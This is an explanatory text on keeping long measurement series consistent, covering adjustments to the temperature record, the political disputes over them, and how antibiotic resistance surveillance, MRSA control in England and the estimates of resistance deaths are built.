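| Average difference, °C | Before | After |
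|---|---|---|
| A − B | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| A − C | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| B − C | −1.6 | −1.6 |

Station A's readings fall by 0.5°C relative to those of both B and C in the same month, while the difference between B and C stays the same. Something must have changed at station A, so the computer program adds 0.5°C to its later readings or, more often, subtracts 0.5°C from the earlier ones. Adjusting the earlier readings lets new ones enter the series without adjustment, but published values from decades ago then keep changing, which critics have presented as dishonest.

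In 2012, Claude Williams, Matthew Menne and Peter Thorne tested whether NOAA's version of the program finds real breaks or creates false trends. They ran it on artificial copies of the American station network, made from climate models with known errors added. The program moved the average trend towards the true one, though it tended to remove only part of the bias where most of the errors pushed in the same direction. It did little harm to data without errors. But comparing neighbouring stations will miss a break if a whole country changes its thermometers in the same month, because all the readings jump together and the differences between stations stay the same.

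Adjustments increase the warming trend over land, considerably so in the United States. But oceans cover most of the planet, and correcting the cold bias of early bucket measurements raises the older sea temperatures. Overall, the adjusted data show somewhat less global warming since the late nineteenth century than the raw data. In recent decades the adjustments have had only a small effect on the global trend.

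### When a category moves and the bacteria do not

To test for resistance, a laboratory usually finds the lowest concentration of a drug that stops a microbe from growing. It compares the result with a clinical breakpoint, the concentration above which the microbe counts as resistant. Expert committees revise breakpoints when they learn more about doses and which patients recover.

In 2008 the American committee raised the penicillin breakpoints for pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia. The increase covered infections that doctors treat by injection, except meningitis. The table applies the old and new rules to 1,000 imaginary samples.

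| Concentration that stops growth, mg/L | Samples | Old category | New category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 or less | 750 | Susceptible | Susceptible |
| 0.12 to 1 | 140 | Intermediate | Susceptible |
| 2 | 60 | Resistant | Susceptible |
| 4 | 40 | Resistant | Intermediate |
| 8 or more | 10 | Resistant | Resistant |

Raising the breakpoint reduces the resistant share from 11 percent to 1 percent, although the bacteria are the same. Lowering a breakpoint has the opposite effect. Because laboratories adopt new rules at different times, a national average may change gradually over several years instead of jumping, which makes the change much easier to mistake for a real trend.

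Redefining the category "intermediate" (I) caused a different kind of break. The category used to include cases where the effect of treatment was uncertain, and many reports added it to "resistant" (R) to give a share of "non-susceptible" bacteria. In 2019 the European committee, EUCAST, kept the letter I but changed its meaning to "susceptible, increased exposure", for cases where the drug should work at a higher dose. It then placed ordinary strains of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a frequent cause of hospital infections, in this category for several standard drugs. A report that kept adding I to R would have shown almost complete resistance in this species to drugs that still worked.

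A surveillance programme can fix this by storing the measured concentrations and reclassifying the old samples, just as NOAA recomputes carbon dioxide from the analyser's voltages. But many archives hold only the letters S, I and R, and even a stored concentration may be too coarse. If the lowest concentration a laboratory tested was 1 mg/L, a result of "1 or less" can't show which samples would pass a new limit of 0.25. Where the data allow it, the programme can publish the share under both rules for the years around the change.

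### When the measured system changes

In the cases so far, the quantity stayed the same while the method changed. Sometimes the nature of the quantity changes, and then there may be no correct offset.

When a city grows around a weather station, buildings and asphalt raise the temperatures it records. The extra warmth is real, but someone tracking the region's climate should remove it from the series, while someone planning for heatwaves in the city should keep it. The right choice depends on what the builder of the series wrote down at the start about what the number stands for, and can't be worked out from the readings alone.

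Changes in treatment can also shift breakpoints, the drug concentrations used to classify bacteria as susceptible or resistant. If doctors begin to use a higher dose safely, some bacteria that used to be untreatable become treatable. The new classification is right for a doctor choosing a drug today, but a series that follows it mixes changes in bacteria with changes in treatment. It is better to keep two series, one using the current breakpoint to track how many infections a drug can treat, and one using a fixed concentration to track how the bacteria are changing. Ideally, the fixed concentration separates ordinary strains from those with acquired resistance.

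An offset between two methods that was once correct can also become wrong as the system being measured changes. NOAA's infrared instruments gave biased results for reference gases with unusually little carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon. Burning fossil fuels slowly lowers the share of carbon-13 in the atmosphere, so the air increasingly differs from what earlier operators measured. The effect is small here, but a side-by-side comparison from 1980 would not prove that two methods still agree today. Revised AI tests and reworded surveys of AI use have both difficulties, because the method and the thing measured change together.

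### The climate monitoring principles

The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS), an international programme, has turned this experience into ten principles. In shortened form, the 2024 list in GCOS's *About Essential Climate Variables* asks operators to:

1. Measure often enough, and in enough places, to separate daily, seasonal and long-term changes.
2. Specify accuracy and stability before building the system, and include reference stations of known uncertainty.
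3. Keep long, uninterrupted stations running for as long as possible.
4. Assess the effect of a change beforehand, and overlap old and new instruments for long enough to find the offset.
5. Document sites, instruments, procedures and software as carefully as the data.
6. Calibrate instruments before use and regularly afterwards, against international units or reference observations.
7. Check routinely for errors and breaks.
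8. Preserve the data and their documentation in secure storage.
9. Give users open access to results and raw data.
10. Turn the observations into datasets, and reprocess them as methods improve.

CEOS's *GCOS Climate Monitoring Principles* reproduces the earlier version, which had ten basic principles from 1999 and ten more for satellites, added in 2003. The basic principles already included overlap, but only the satellite principles had explicit rules on calibration and access to raw data. The 2024 list extends those rules to every kind of instrument.

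Neither version specifies how many months an overlap should last. As in the thermometer example, that depends on the scatter of the differences and the trend the series is used to detect. The principles also use "should" instead of "shall", and in 2024 the scientific body of the UN climate convention only encouraged governments to consider them. An operator who needs money for a second instrument can cite principle four, but no government has to provide it.

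## Independent replication of the temperature record and the political attacks on it

Climatologists make many choices when they remove breaks from station records, and critics can suspect them of choosing whatever makes the record show more warming. Publishing the raw data and code addresses part of that suspicion. It helps more if other people rebuild the record from scratch, especially people who would like to find it wrong.

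### Eight records of one planet

Several organisations estimate the global temperature every year. The UN's weather agency combined eight of these records for 2025, and WMO (2026) lists how each one ranked the year:

| Record | Producer | Rank of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GISTEMP | NASA | 2nd |
| NOAAGlobalTemp | NOAA | 3rd |
| HadCRUT5 | Met Office and University of East Anglia | 3rd |
| Berkeley Earth | Non-profit group in California | 3rd |
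| DCENT | British and American researchers | 2nd |
| CMST | Chinese researchers | 3rd |
| ERA5 | European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts | 3rd |
| JRA-3Q | Japan Meteorological Agency | 3rd |

The first six rely on thermometers at weather stations and on ships and buoys, with statistical methods to fill the gaps. ERA5 and JRA-3Q are reanalyses, which combine past observations, including satellite data, with a weather model that calculates temperatures even where nobody measured them.

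In all eight records, 2023, 2024 and 2025 are the three warmest years. The combined figure for 2025 is 1.44 ± 0.13°C above the 1850–1900 average. The Hong Kong Observatory's *Vital indicators of climate change* gives about 1.43°C, based on nine datasets, including one from the China Meteorological Administration.

The 1.44°C figure is more open to dispute over nineteenth-century ship measurements than over modern weather stations, because most of its 0.13°C uncertainty comes from the nineteenth century. WMO first measures each record against its own 1981–2010 average. It then adds 0.69°C, the estimate of earlier warming since 1850–1900 from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. That estimate is uncertain by 0.12°C. Because independent errors add as squares, the disagreement among the eight records contributes only about √(0.13² −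 0.12²), or 0.05°C.

Small differences still matter near a threshold. Insurance Journal's *2025 Among World's Three Hottest Years on Record* (2026) reports that the European Centre's average for 2023 to 2025 reached 1.5°C. WMO's combined average for the same years is 1.48°C.

### How independent the records are

Two records can agree because both are right or because both contain the same faulty readings, so it helps to examine separately where their data, methods and funding come from.

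The records share much of their data, particularly for the oceans, which cover 71 percent of the planet. *Assessing recent warming using instrumentally homogeneous sea surface temperature records* (Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues, 2017) lists six groups that produced global temperature records. The ocean data for all six came from just three series, which drew on the same international archive of ship and buoy readings. On land, every group depends on national weather services, though some use far more stations than others. The University of East Anglia's 2006 land record used 4,138 stations, while Berkeley Earth's *Global Temperature Report for 2025* counts 57,685.

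The methods differ more. In the British ocean series of the time, a reading counted only towards the month and the 5-degree square of ocean it came from, so some squares stayed empty. NOAA filled such gaps using known patterns that link temperatures in distant regions. Berkeley Earth cuts a station's record in two where it finds a break and treats the pieces as separate stations, instead of adjusting one to match the other.

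The American, Chinese, Japanese, British and other European governments pay for most of this work. An American motive to exaggerate warming would not explain why China publishes the same curve. For anyone who distrusts all governments, Berkeley Earth comes closest to a privately funded record.

### Badly sited stations in the United States

Anthony Watts, an American blogger and former television weatherman, organised volunteers to photograph the weather stations behind the US temperature record. They found many thermometers next to heated buildings or paved surfaces. Watts argued in 2009 that the record probably exaggerated the warming of the previous 30 years or so.

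The photographs accurately showed the poor siting. *Earth Atmospheric Land Surface Temperature and Station Quality in US*, a paper from the Berkeley Earth project, uses a later version of the survey, in which only 15 of 1,009 stations are in the best class. But bad siting creates a false trend only if it gets worse over time and the change affects the readings.

Menne, Williams and Palecki (2010), in *On the reliability of the U.S. surface temperature record*, tested this with the volunteers' own ratings. They had ratings for just over 40 percent of the network's 1,218 stations, and compared 71 well-sited stations with 454 poorly sited ones. These are the trends since 1980, in °C per decade:

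| | Well sited | Poorly sited |
|---|---|---|
| Daily maximum, unadjusted | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Daily maximum, adjusted | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Daily minimum, unadjusted | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Daily minimum, adjusted | 0.23 | 0.25 |

In the unadjusted data, the average of maximum and minimum temperatures rose by 0.17°C per decade at poorly sited stations and about 0.23°C at well-sited ones. If bad siting had inflated the trend, the poorly sited stations should have warmed faster. The cause was a new electronic thermometer that NOAA introduced from the mid-1980s. Staff often installed it close to a building because its cable had to reach an indoor display. But it recorded lower maximums than the old glass thermometer, and this outweighed any heat from the building. About 75 percent of the poorly sited stations had the new thermometer, compared with about 30 percent of the well-sited ones.

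The adjusted trends are higher than the unadjusted ones at both well-sited and poorly sited stations. Menne and colleagues also checked whether the adjustment program had spread false warming from the poorly sited stations to the well-sited ones, as a critic could suspect. Once they had corrected for observers switching from afternoon to morning readings, adjusting the well-sited records by comparison with neighbouring stations barely changed them.

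NOAA's scientists also used a separate network that the agency had built to the highest siting standards, with three thermometers at every station. For 2004 to 2008, its monthly anomalies matched the adjusted national record almost exactly, with a squared correlation of 0.998 for maximums and 0.996 for minimums. Five years is too short to verify a 30-year trend, but the new network will become a better check as its record grows. In the paper, the scientists thanked Watts and his volunteers, whose ratings they had needed to run the test.

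### The emails of 2009

In November 2009, shortly before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen, someone stole and published about 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia. CRU produced the land part of the British temperature record. Critics accused its scientists of hiding data and of adjusting it to fabricate recent warming.

The university commissioned a review under Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant. His team built a land temperature record without CRU's help. It downloaded station data from two public archives, wrote a program in less than two days, and calculated the global average from one adjusted and two unadjusted datasets. All three curves agreed very well with CRU's. *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010) concludes that CRU could not have withheld the raw data, since anyone could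 download it, and that CRU's adjustments had no significant effect on the global result. CRU had adjusted data from only 298 of the 4,138 stations in its 2006 version.

The test showed that CRU had done its calculations honestly, but it used readings from the same thermometers. The team explicitly left open whether any of these analyses had dealt properly with urban warming or with the fall in the number of stations after 1991.

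The critics were largely right about access to data. People had asked CRU since 2002 for a list of the stations it used, without which nobody could repeat its calculation exactly. The university refused a formal request in January 2007, on the grounds that the raw data were public, and released the list that October after an appeal. Phil Jones, who led the work, had written in 2005 that if critics learned of the new Freedom of Information Act, "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone". The review criticised CRU as unhelpful and defensive, and found evidence that people might have deleted emails to keep them from future requests.

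The review also found that a graph Jones had supplied for the cover of a 1999 WMO report was misleading, because it cut off one tree-ring series after 1960 and spliced in thermometer data without disclosure.

The review did not uphold a complaint about Chinese weather stations. A 1990 paper by Jones and others on urban warming had relied on these stations not having moved, and Jones told *Nature* in 2010 that some "probably did move". But he and two colleagues had reanalysed the Chinese data in 2008 and confirmed the original result for 1954 to 1983. The review accepted this answer, although Jones was checking his own work.

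Many critics rejected the review. Climate Audit's *Muir Russell Skipped Jones’ Interviews* (2010), a post on the Canadian critic Stephen McIntyre's blog, objects that only 25 of the emails mentioned the land record and that most of the serious questions concerned tree rings and the IPCC. That is a fair point about the emails, but the allegation of fabricated modern warming was about thermometers. Montford, in *Climategate Inquiries*, argues that the British inquiries were hurried and not independent enough of the people under investigation. The university commissioned the review of its own staff, so readers had some reason for doubt. But they can check the temperature curve without trusting the panel, by repeating the calculation. Several amateur bloggers did so and got very similar results, according to Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics.

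### A critic builds his own record

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had doubts about the earlier studies and started Berkeley Earth to investigate them. Scientific American reports that his initial funding included $150,000 from a foundation started by the oil billionaire Charles Koch, which had supported opponents of mainstream climate science. The project's first results, in 2011, agreed with those of NASA, NOAA and the British group.

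Muller accepted the warming, but in November 2011 he still said that the human share of it was an open question. The Christian Science Monitor's *Prominent climate change denier now admits he was wrong* recounts that in 2012, after comparing the temperature curve with possible causes, he concluded that solar activity had played a negligible part and announced his change of mind in the *New York Times* under the headline "The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic".

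Berkeley Earth took its readings from much the same weather services as everyone else, so its data were not very independent. Its value came from its new method and from the people behind it, since neither Muller nor the Koch foundation had any obvious reason to want the existing record confirmed.

### The "pause" and the subpoena

Global temperature seemed to rise more slowly after 1998. In 2013 the IPCC estimated that the warming trend from 1998 to 2012 was between a third and a half of the trend from 1951 to 2012. Many people began to speak of a pause, or hiatus, in global warming.

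In June 2015 Thomas Karl, who directed NOAA's climate data centre, published a study in *Science* with eight colleagues in which the slowdown in warming largely disappeared. The main reason was a new version of NOAA's ocean series. Ships supplied about 80 percent of sea temperature readings in 1990, but by 2015 buoys supplied about 80 percent. Ships read about 0.12°C warmer than buoys. If the sea had not warmed, this shift would have lowered the measured average by 0.6 × 0.12, or about 0.07°C, a false cooling of roughly 0.03°C per decade.

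Karl's team added 0.12°C to the buoy readings to remove this effect. Subtracting 0.12°C from the ship readings instead would have given the same trend. The team also gave buoys more weight because they are more accurate. The largest change was to continue correcting ship readings after 1941. NOAA had left these later readings uncorrected because it assumed that ships had finished switching from buckets to engine intakes, but better records showed that some crews still used buckets. Continuing the correction accounted for 0.030 of the 0.064°C per decade increase in the trend for 2000 to 2014.

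A correction can change a short trend much more than a long one. The revision more than doubled the global trend for 1998 to 2012, from 0.039 to 0.086°C per decade, but raised the trend since 1880 only from 0.065 to 0.068°C.

Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican who chaired the House science committee, began an investigation in July 2015. *NOAA, House Science Committee At Impasse Over Climate Science Documents* (Henry, 2015) describes the dispute. NOAA said it had handed over the data and methods but refused to release internal emails, arguing that scientists need confidentiality to discuss their work frankly. Smith issued a subpoena on 13 October. He said that Americans had "every right to be suspicious when NOAA alters data" and then refuses to explain its decisions. The committee's senior Democrat, Eddie Bernice Johnson, replied that Congress needed a rational basis for such demands, and the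 American Meteorological Society warned of intimidation.

Smith continued to press NOAA in February 2016, after it had produced 301 pages. He asked it to search for terms including "Obama" and "Clean Power Plan", the president's programme to limit emissions from power stations, according to Government Executive's *House Science Chairman Pressures NOAA Anew on Climate Change Study* (2016).

### A test against buoys, satellites and floats

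Emails could show what NOAA's scientists hoped to find, but not whether the ocean correction was right. Hausfather and colleagues, two of whom worked at Berkeley Earth, tested it by building or collecting sea temperature records that each relied on one kind of instrument. With no mix of ships and buoys, these records had no offset to correct. The team then compared them with the series that combined instruments, over the parts of the ocean where both had data. From 1997 to 2015 the combined series had these trends:

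| Ocean series | °C per decade |
|---|---|
| NOAA, old version | 0.07 |
| Japan Meteorological Agency | 0.08 |
| Met Office | 0.09 |
| NOAA, new version | 0.12 |

The trends in the buoy-only and satellite records did not differ significantly from the trend in NOAA's new version. Both showed significantly faster warming than the other three series. Since NOAA's new version gives extra weight to buoys, the buoy comparison mainly shows that a different method produces the same result from the same data. The satellite data are better evidence because NOAA had not used them. The satellite record was experimental and still depended partly on buoys, but it closely matched a fully independent satellite record that ran until 2011.

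The results from Argo floats, robots that measure the ocean at different depths, were less clear. Too few of them were in the water before 2005. Two of the three analyses of Argo data supported NOAA's new version. The third found a trend between those of the old and new versions and could not rule out either.

Before Karl's revision, three ocean series from three countries agreed to within 0.02°C per decade, but all three were probably too low. Their authors and methods differed, but they relied on the same ships, whose readings had drifted cool. It took a different kind of instrument to find the shared error, which may be the most useful result of the dispute for someone setting up a measurement series.

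### Was there a slowdown?

Even after NOAA corrected the ocean data, some climate scientists maintained that warming really had slowed. An article from US CLIVAR, an American climate research programme, compares the early 2000s with the previous two decades, when warming was fast, and rejects the claim that bad data created the slowdown. Karl's team had compared 2000 to 2014 with 1950 to 1999, a period that includes earlier decades of little warming. Reason, a libertarian magazine, complained that Hausfather and colleagues did not cite a 2016 paper by the Canadian climate scientist John Fyfe and others that found a real slowdown. The complaint has some merit, but Hausfather and colleagues were testing NOAA's corrections, whose accuracy does not depend on which decades are compared.

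The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepted Karl's figure for the sake of argument and pointed out that warming from 1998 to 2014 was still slower than in nearly all of 108 climate model runs. This objection is to the models, so correcting the thermometer readings would not answer it.

Fifteen years was also a short period for judging a trend. In the trend-detection formula of Weatherhead and colleagues, a trend of 0.12°C per decade with monthly noise of 0.1°C and a strong autocorrelation of 0.8 takes about 19 years to detect. The noise figures are illustrative, but they show why two sides could disagree about the same 15 years. In its significance test, Karl's team accepted a 10 percent risk of a false alarm instead of the usual 5 percent. In all eight of WMO's datasets, every year from 2015 to 2025 was warmer than any year before 2015.

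The complaint about NOAA's handling of the study had more substance. In February 2017 John Bates, who had been responsible for NOAA's climate archive, said that Karl's team had not properly archived its data. The Washington Times (2017) cites a *Daily Mail* report in which Karl admitted that the data were not in the archive when the paper came out. Hausfather replies in *Zeke Hausfather on Climate Science Archiving* that the data were publicly available. Both statements can be true, because scientists can post data online without completing an agency's formal archiving procedure.

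The Department of Commerce, which oversees NOAA, commissioned a review from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. After reading the internal emails, MITRE found no evidence that the study had falsified or intentionally distorted data. It did find that NOAA had not fully followed its own procedures. The paper lacked a disclaimer saying that it was not an official government product. In the department's *MITRE Releases Report Examining NOAA Internal Policies and Karl Study* (2018), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross blamed some of the controversy on the missing disclaimer.

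### The Energy Department's report of 2025

In 2025 the US government took up the critics' case. Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five scientists for a Climate Working Group shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 researchers preparing the next National Climate Assessment. One of the five was the economist Ross McKitrick, whose 2010 submission to the Russell review contained what the review considered the most substantive criticism of CRU. The group's July report questions the severity of global warming, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

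The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited the report 22 times in its proposal to repeal the endangerment finding, its determination that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare. More than 85 scientists quickly published a rebuttal. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued over the way Wright had set up the group, and on 30 January 2026 a federal court ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and balanced membership. The court did not decide whether the report's science was sound.

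This time the critics' emails became public. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026), a press release by one of the plaintiffs, quotes an official who told the group that EPA would wait for its work and use it in the new rule. One member circulated an essay as a good explanation of why the government might prefer to act without a science paper.

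The working group mainly disputed how much harm warming does, which rebuilding the temperature record can't settle. But replication made it very hard to claim that scientists had invented the warming. Muller, who had doubted the data and methods, could test both and was persuaded. Smith suspected political motives, so he remained unsatisfied and kept asking for emails after NOAA had given him the data.

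## Combining data from many countries: surveillance of antibiotic resistance

Figures for antibiotic resistance are harder to combine across countries than temperature readings. Weather stations in Peru and Japan measure the same quantity, so several groups could rebuild the global temperature record and compare their results. But two countries with identical bacteria can report very different resistance percentages because their doctors send samples from different kinds of patients to the laboratory.

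### How a resistance percentage is made

When a doctor suspects that a hospital patient has bacteria in the blood, a nurse takes a blood sample and the laboratory keeps it warm to see whether any grow. If they do, the laboratory identifies the species, tests it against a range of drugs, and uses clinical breakpoints to class it as susceptible or resistant to each one. A surveillance network collects these results from many laboratories, usually counting only the first sample from each patient. The resistance percentage is the share of tested samples that contain resistant bacteria.

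In hospitals with little money, doctors often give a standard antibiotic first and order a test only if the patient doesn't recover. The patients who are tested are therefore much more likely than others to have a resistant infection. In a hypothetical example, a hospital treats 1,000 infections in a year, 100 of them resistant, and provides 500,000 patient-days of care. The standard drug fails in all 100 resistant infections and in 90 of the others.

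| Patients tested | Samples | Resistant | Percentage resistant | Resistant cases per 10,000 patient-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 2.0 |
| All whose first treatment failed | 190 | 100 | 53% | 2.0 |
| Half of those whose first treatment failed | 95 | 50 | 53% | 1.0 |

Testing only the failures raises the percentage from 10 to 53, although the bacteria are the same. The rate per patient-day stays correct as long as the laboratory finds every resistant case. For this reason de Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016), in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, consider rates much more reliable than percentages for national figures. But few countries collect the data to calculate rates, and a rate will be too low if the laboratory misses resistant cases.

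Selective testing can also create a false trend. If this hospital got the money to test everyone, its reported resistance would fall from 53 to 10 percent, which would look like a large improvement even if actual resistance had not changed.

The percentage of infections that are resistant can also fall because non-resistant infections become more common. *Staphylococcus aureus* is a bacterium that many people carry harmlessly in the nose, and MRSA is the form that resists methicillin and most related drugs. In Europe, MRSA's share of *S. aureus* bloodstream infections fell between 2005 and 2018. *Staphylococcus aureus bloodstream infections* finds that the number of MRSA cases fell too, but that the percentage fell mainly because non-resistant infections increased. With 100 resistant and 300 non-resistant infections, the resistant share is 25 percent. If non-resistant infections rise to 400,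 the share drops to 20 percent, even though there are as many resistant infections as before.

### Four surveillance networks

| Network | Start | Coverage | Sampling rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANMAP (Denmark) | 1995 | Patients, farm animals and meat, plus antibiotic use | Comparable tests on bacteria from all three | One small, rich country |
| NARMS (United States) | 1996 | Intestinal bacteria from patients, shop meat and slaughtered animals | States send every 20th *Salmonella* sample from patients to a central laboratory | Leaves out most hospital infections |
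| EARS-Net (Europe) | 1998 | Infections of the blood and spinal fluid | First sample per patient per year | Too many large specialist hospitals |
| GLASS (World Health Organization) | 2015 | 127 countries and three territories enrolled by the end of 2024 | Countries submit totals in a standard format | Many countries test few patients |

Denmark combines data on resistance in people, animals and food, which lets researchers follow resistance from the farm. Until a 1995 ban, Danish farmers gave chickens and pigs avoparcin, a growth-promoting antibiotic closely related to the hospital drug vancomycin. Frank Aarestrup and colleagues reported in 2001 that the resistant share of one intestinal bacterium in chickens had fallen from 73 percent in 1995 to 6 percent in 2000. In pigs, resistance hardly fell until farmers also cut back on a second drug, tylosin. Data from hospital patients alone would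 not have shown either result.

NARMS also covers the food chain, with separate federal agencies monitoring patients, retail meat and animals. Its human data depend on people seeing a doctor and giving a stool sample, which few people with mild food poisoning do.

EARS-Net collects data only on serious infections, because they are easier to define consistently. The proportion of hospitals taking part varies between countries, and de Kraker and colleagues point out that large specialist hospitals are much more likely to join than small ones. Specialist hospitals treat sicker patients, who have often already had several courses of antibiotics, so these hospitals' figures may not represent the country as a whole.

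### The latest GLASS results

WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* draws on more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections from 110 countries between 2016 and 2023. In 2023, about one in six infections was resistant. From 2018 to 2023, resistance rose in more than 40 percent of the bacterium-drug combinations that WHO tracked, typically by 5 to 15 percent a year. One of the fastest increases was in *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections. Its resistance to imipenem, a drug doctors usually keep in reserve, grew by about 15 percent a year, enough to double in five years.

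The differences between regions are less certain. WHO reports that one in three infections is resistant in its South-East Asia and Eastern Mediterranean regions, and one in five in Africa. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* advises caution because 48 percent of countries sent no data for 2023 and about half of the 104 that sent data lacked the systems to produce reliable figures.

The countries with the weakest surveillance often report the highest resistance, as in the invented hospital. Knight notes in *WHO's 2025 GLASS Report* that fewer than 0.3 percent of clinical laboratories in sub-Saharan Africa can both grow bacteria and run automated resistance tests. WHO's statisticians try to correct for selective testing by including the number of samples per head of population in their model and estimating what a country's resistance percentage would be if it tested more people. This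 is better than using the raw figures, but countries that test little may also have more resistance for other reasons, such as poor sanitation, and the model can't fully separate those effects from the effect of selective testing.

Knight finds the upward trends more convincing than the levels. Wider testing should add more ordinary infections to the data and lower the percentage that are resistant, so an increase despite wider testing is probably real. This reasoning applies only to countries that did test more.

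Progress on laboratories is slow. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) found that only 36 percent of the 183 countries surveyed had a national reference laboratory equipped to test selected bacteria and fungi. The 2030 target is 80 percent.

### How England cut its MRSA infections

MRSA's share of *S. aureus* bloodstream infections in the United Kingdom rose from 1 or 2 percent in the early 1990s to around 40 percent by 2000, according to *Applications and benefits of the British Society for Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Resistance Surveillance*. Two new strains had spread through hospitals. In 2001 the government made reporting of MRSA bloodstream infections mandatory in England, and counting every case avoided the problems with percentages.

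At first, reporting alone did little to reduce MRSA bloodstream infections. The national count rose from 7,291 in 2001/02 to about 7,700 in 2003/04. In November 2004 the government set a target of halving the 2003/04 count by April 2008. *Impact of universal screening on MRSA bacteremias in a single acute NHS organisation*, a study of one hospital trust, gives the target as a 60 percent cut. Also in 2004, hospitals began the Cleanyourhands campaign and had to provide alcohol hand rub at every bedside.

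The pressure increased in 2006. *Qualitative study of views and experiences of performance management for healthcare-associated infections* lists a new legal code of practice under the Health Act, visits to hospitals by government improvement teams, and a rule that made chief executives personally responsible for the accuracy of their infection data. *Zero tolerance for healthcare-associated MRSA bacteraemia* reports that the count had fallen 87 percent since 2001/02, to 924 in 2012/13.

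The timing makes it hard to credit the target with the whole fall. Walker, Peto and colleagues (2008) found in *Are There Better Methods of Monitoring MRSA Control than Bacteraemia Surveillance* that infections at one Oxford hospital peaked in July 2003 and then fell by 18 percent a year, so the decline began more than a year before the target. The north-east England trust in the universal screening study had its worst year in 2005/06, after the target. There were still about 7,100 cases nationally that year, and most of the national decline came after the measures of 2006.

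*National observational study to evaluate the Cleanyourhands campaign (NOSEC)* (Stone, 2011) describes how researchers evaluated the campaign in all 187 acute hospitals in England and Wales by comparing each hospital's quarterly infections with its purchases of soap and hand rub. *The effect of improved hand hygiene on nosocomial MRSA control* reports that each extra millilitre of hand rub per patient per day was associated with 1 percent fewer MRSA infections, but only in the last four quarters. It also reports that the Health Act and the team visits were both strongly associated with falling rates. Since they happened at about the same time, their separate effects are hard to tell apart.

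A target also gives hospitals a reason to test less blood and so find fewer cases. But the same blood tests detect ordinary *S. aureus*, and *Why sensitive bacteria are resistant to hospital infection control* reports that its rate rose slightly between 2004 and 2008, from 2.7 to 3.0 per 10,000 bed days, while the MRSA rate fell from 1.9 to 0.9. Less testing would have lowered both rates, so it can't explain the fall in MRSA.

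The same comparison suggests that cleaner hands were not the only cause, since they should have reduced both kinds of infection. Hospitals also screened patients for MRSA and treated or isolated carriers, which would affect mainly MRSA. The MRSA strains may also have been declining for biological reasons. *Prospective genomic surveillance of methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus (MRSA) associated with bloodstream infection* says that surveillance and infection control probably played a major part, but leaves open whether changes in MRSA itself contributed.

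*Policy implementation for methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus in seven European countries* found larger reductions in MRSA in countries with mandatory surveillance. Those countries also tended to have more of the other policies against MRSA, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reporting. In England, the reports supplied the baseline for the target and showed which hospitals were failing, but MRSA fell steeply only when the government also put pressure on managers.

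The English count then levelled off. *A comparison of the nationally important infection prevention and control documents* gives 106 hospital-assigned cases for January to March 2014 and 100 for the same months of 2017. Scotland stopped publishing a separate MRSA figure and combined it with the figure for ordinary *S. aureus*, which was increasing. The combined series no longer shows Scotland's earlier success against MRSA.

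### O'Neill's 10 million deaths

A resistance percentage for one bacterium and one drug means little to a finance minister, who can more easily compare a death toll with the figures for malaria or cancer. Ordinary death statistics don't provide that toll, because they assign each death a single underlying cause. If a cancer patient dies of a resistant bloodstream infection from a drip line, the statistics record a cancer death.

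In 2014 the British prime minister commissioned a review led by the economist Jim O'Neill. According to *Resistance proportions for eight priority antibiotic-bacterium combinations in OECD, EU/EEA and G20 countries*, the review estimated that resistant infections, including malaria, HIV and tuberculosis, were killing about 700,000 people a year. It projected 10 million deaths a year by 2050. Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024) write in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* that this projection helped to establish resistance as one of the most pressing threats to health. WHO adopted a global action plan in 2015, and the UN General Assembly held a high-level meeting on resistance in 2016.

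The projection came from the consultancy KPMG. De Kraker and colleagues went through its calculation for bacterial infections:

1. KPMG took the number of bloodstream infections from EARS-Net and scaled it up to whole countries. For countries outside the network, it multiplied the European average rate by the population.
2. It multiplied the infections by each country's resistance percentage, with all the sampling bias that contains.
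3. It estimated infections elsewhere in the body using ratios from two small studies. One, in Brooklyn, had 12 resistant *Klebsiella* bloodstream infections, and the other, at a Spanish hospital, had four from MRSA.
4. It applied death rates of between 0.2 and 30 percent per infection, taken from an earlier European report that did not explain how it had derived them.
5. For the future, it assumed that resistance would quickly rise by 40 percentage points and then stay level, and that infections would double.

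De Kraker and colleagues found no data to support the last step, and the chapter containing the 10 million estimate gave no range of uncertainty. The review did call its figures "broad brush estimates", but few people who repeated the number mentioned this. The critics agreed that resistance was a serious problem needing urgent action, but they feared that an unreliable figure would weaken the case for action.

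### The GRAM estimates

The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project (GRAM) uses far more data. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022) combines estimates of deaths involving infection, the type of infection, the bacterium responsible, the percentage resistant, and the extra risk of death that resistance brings.

GRAM gives two totals. Deaths "associated" with resistance are all deaths that would not have happened if the people with resistant infections had had no infection. Deaths "attributable" to resistance are those that would not have happened if the same infections had been treatable with the usual drugs. Suppose 500 people die of resistant infections, and resistance makes death 1.3 times as likely. The associated deaths are 500, but 500 ÷ 1.3, or about 385, would have died anyway, so only 115 are attributable. Naghavi and colleagues give these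 totals, in millions of deaths a year:

| | 1990 | 2019 | 2021 | 2050 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.91 |
| Associated | 4.78 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 8.22 |

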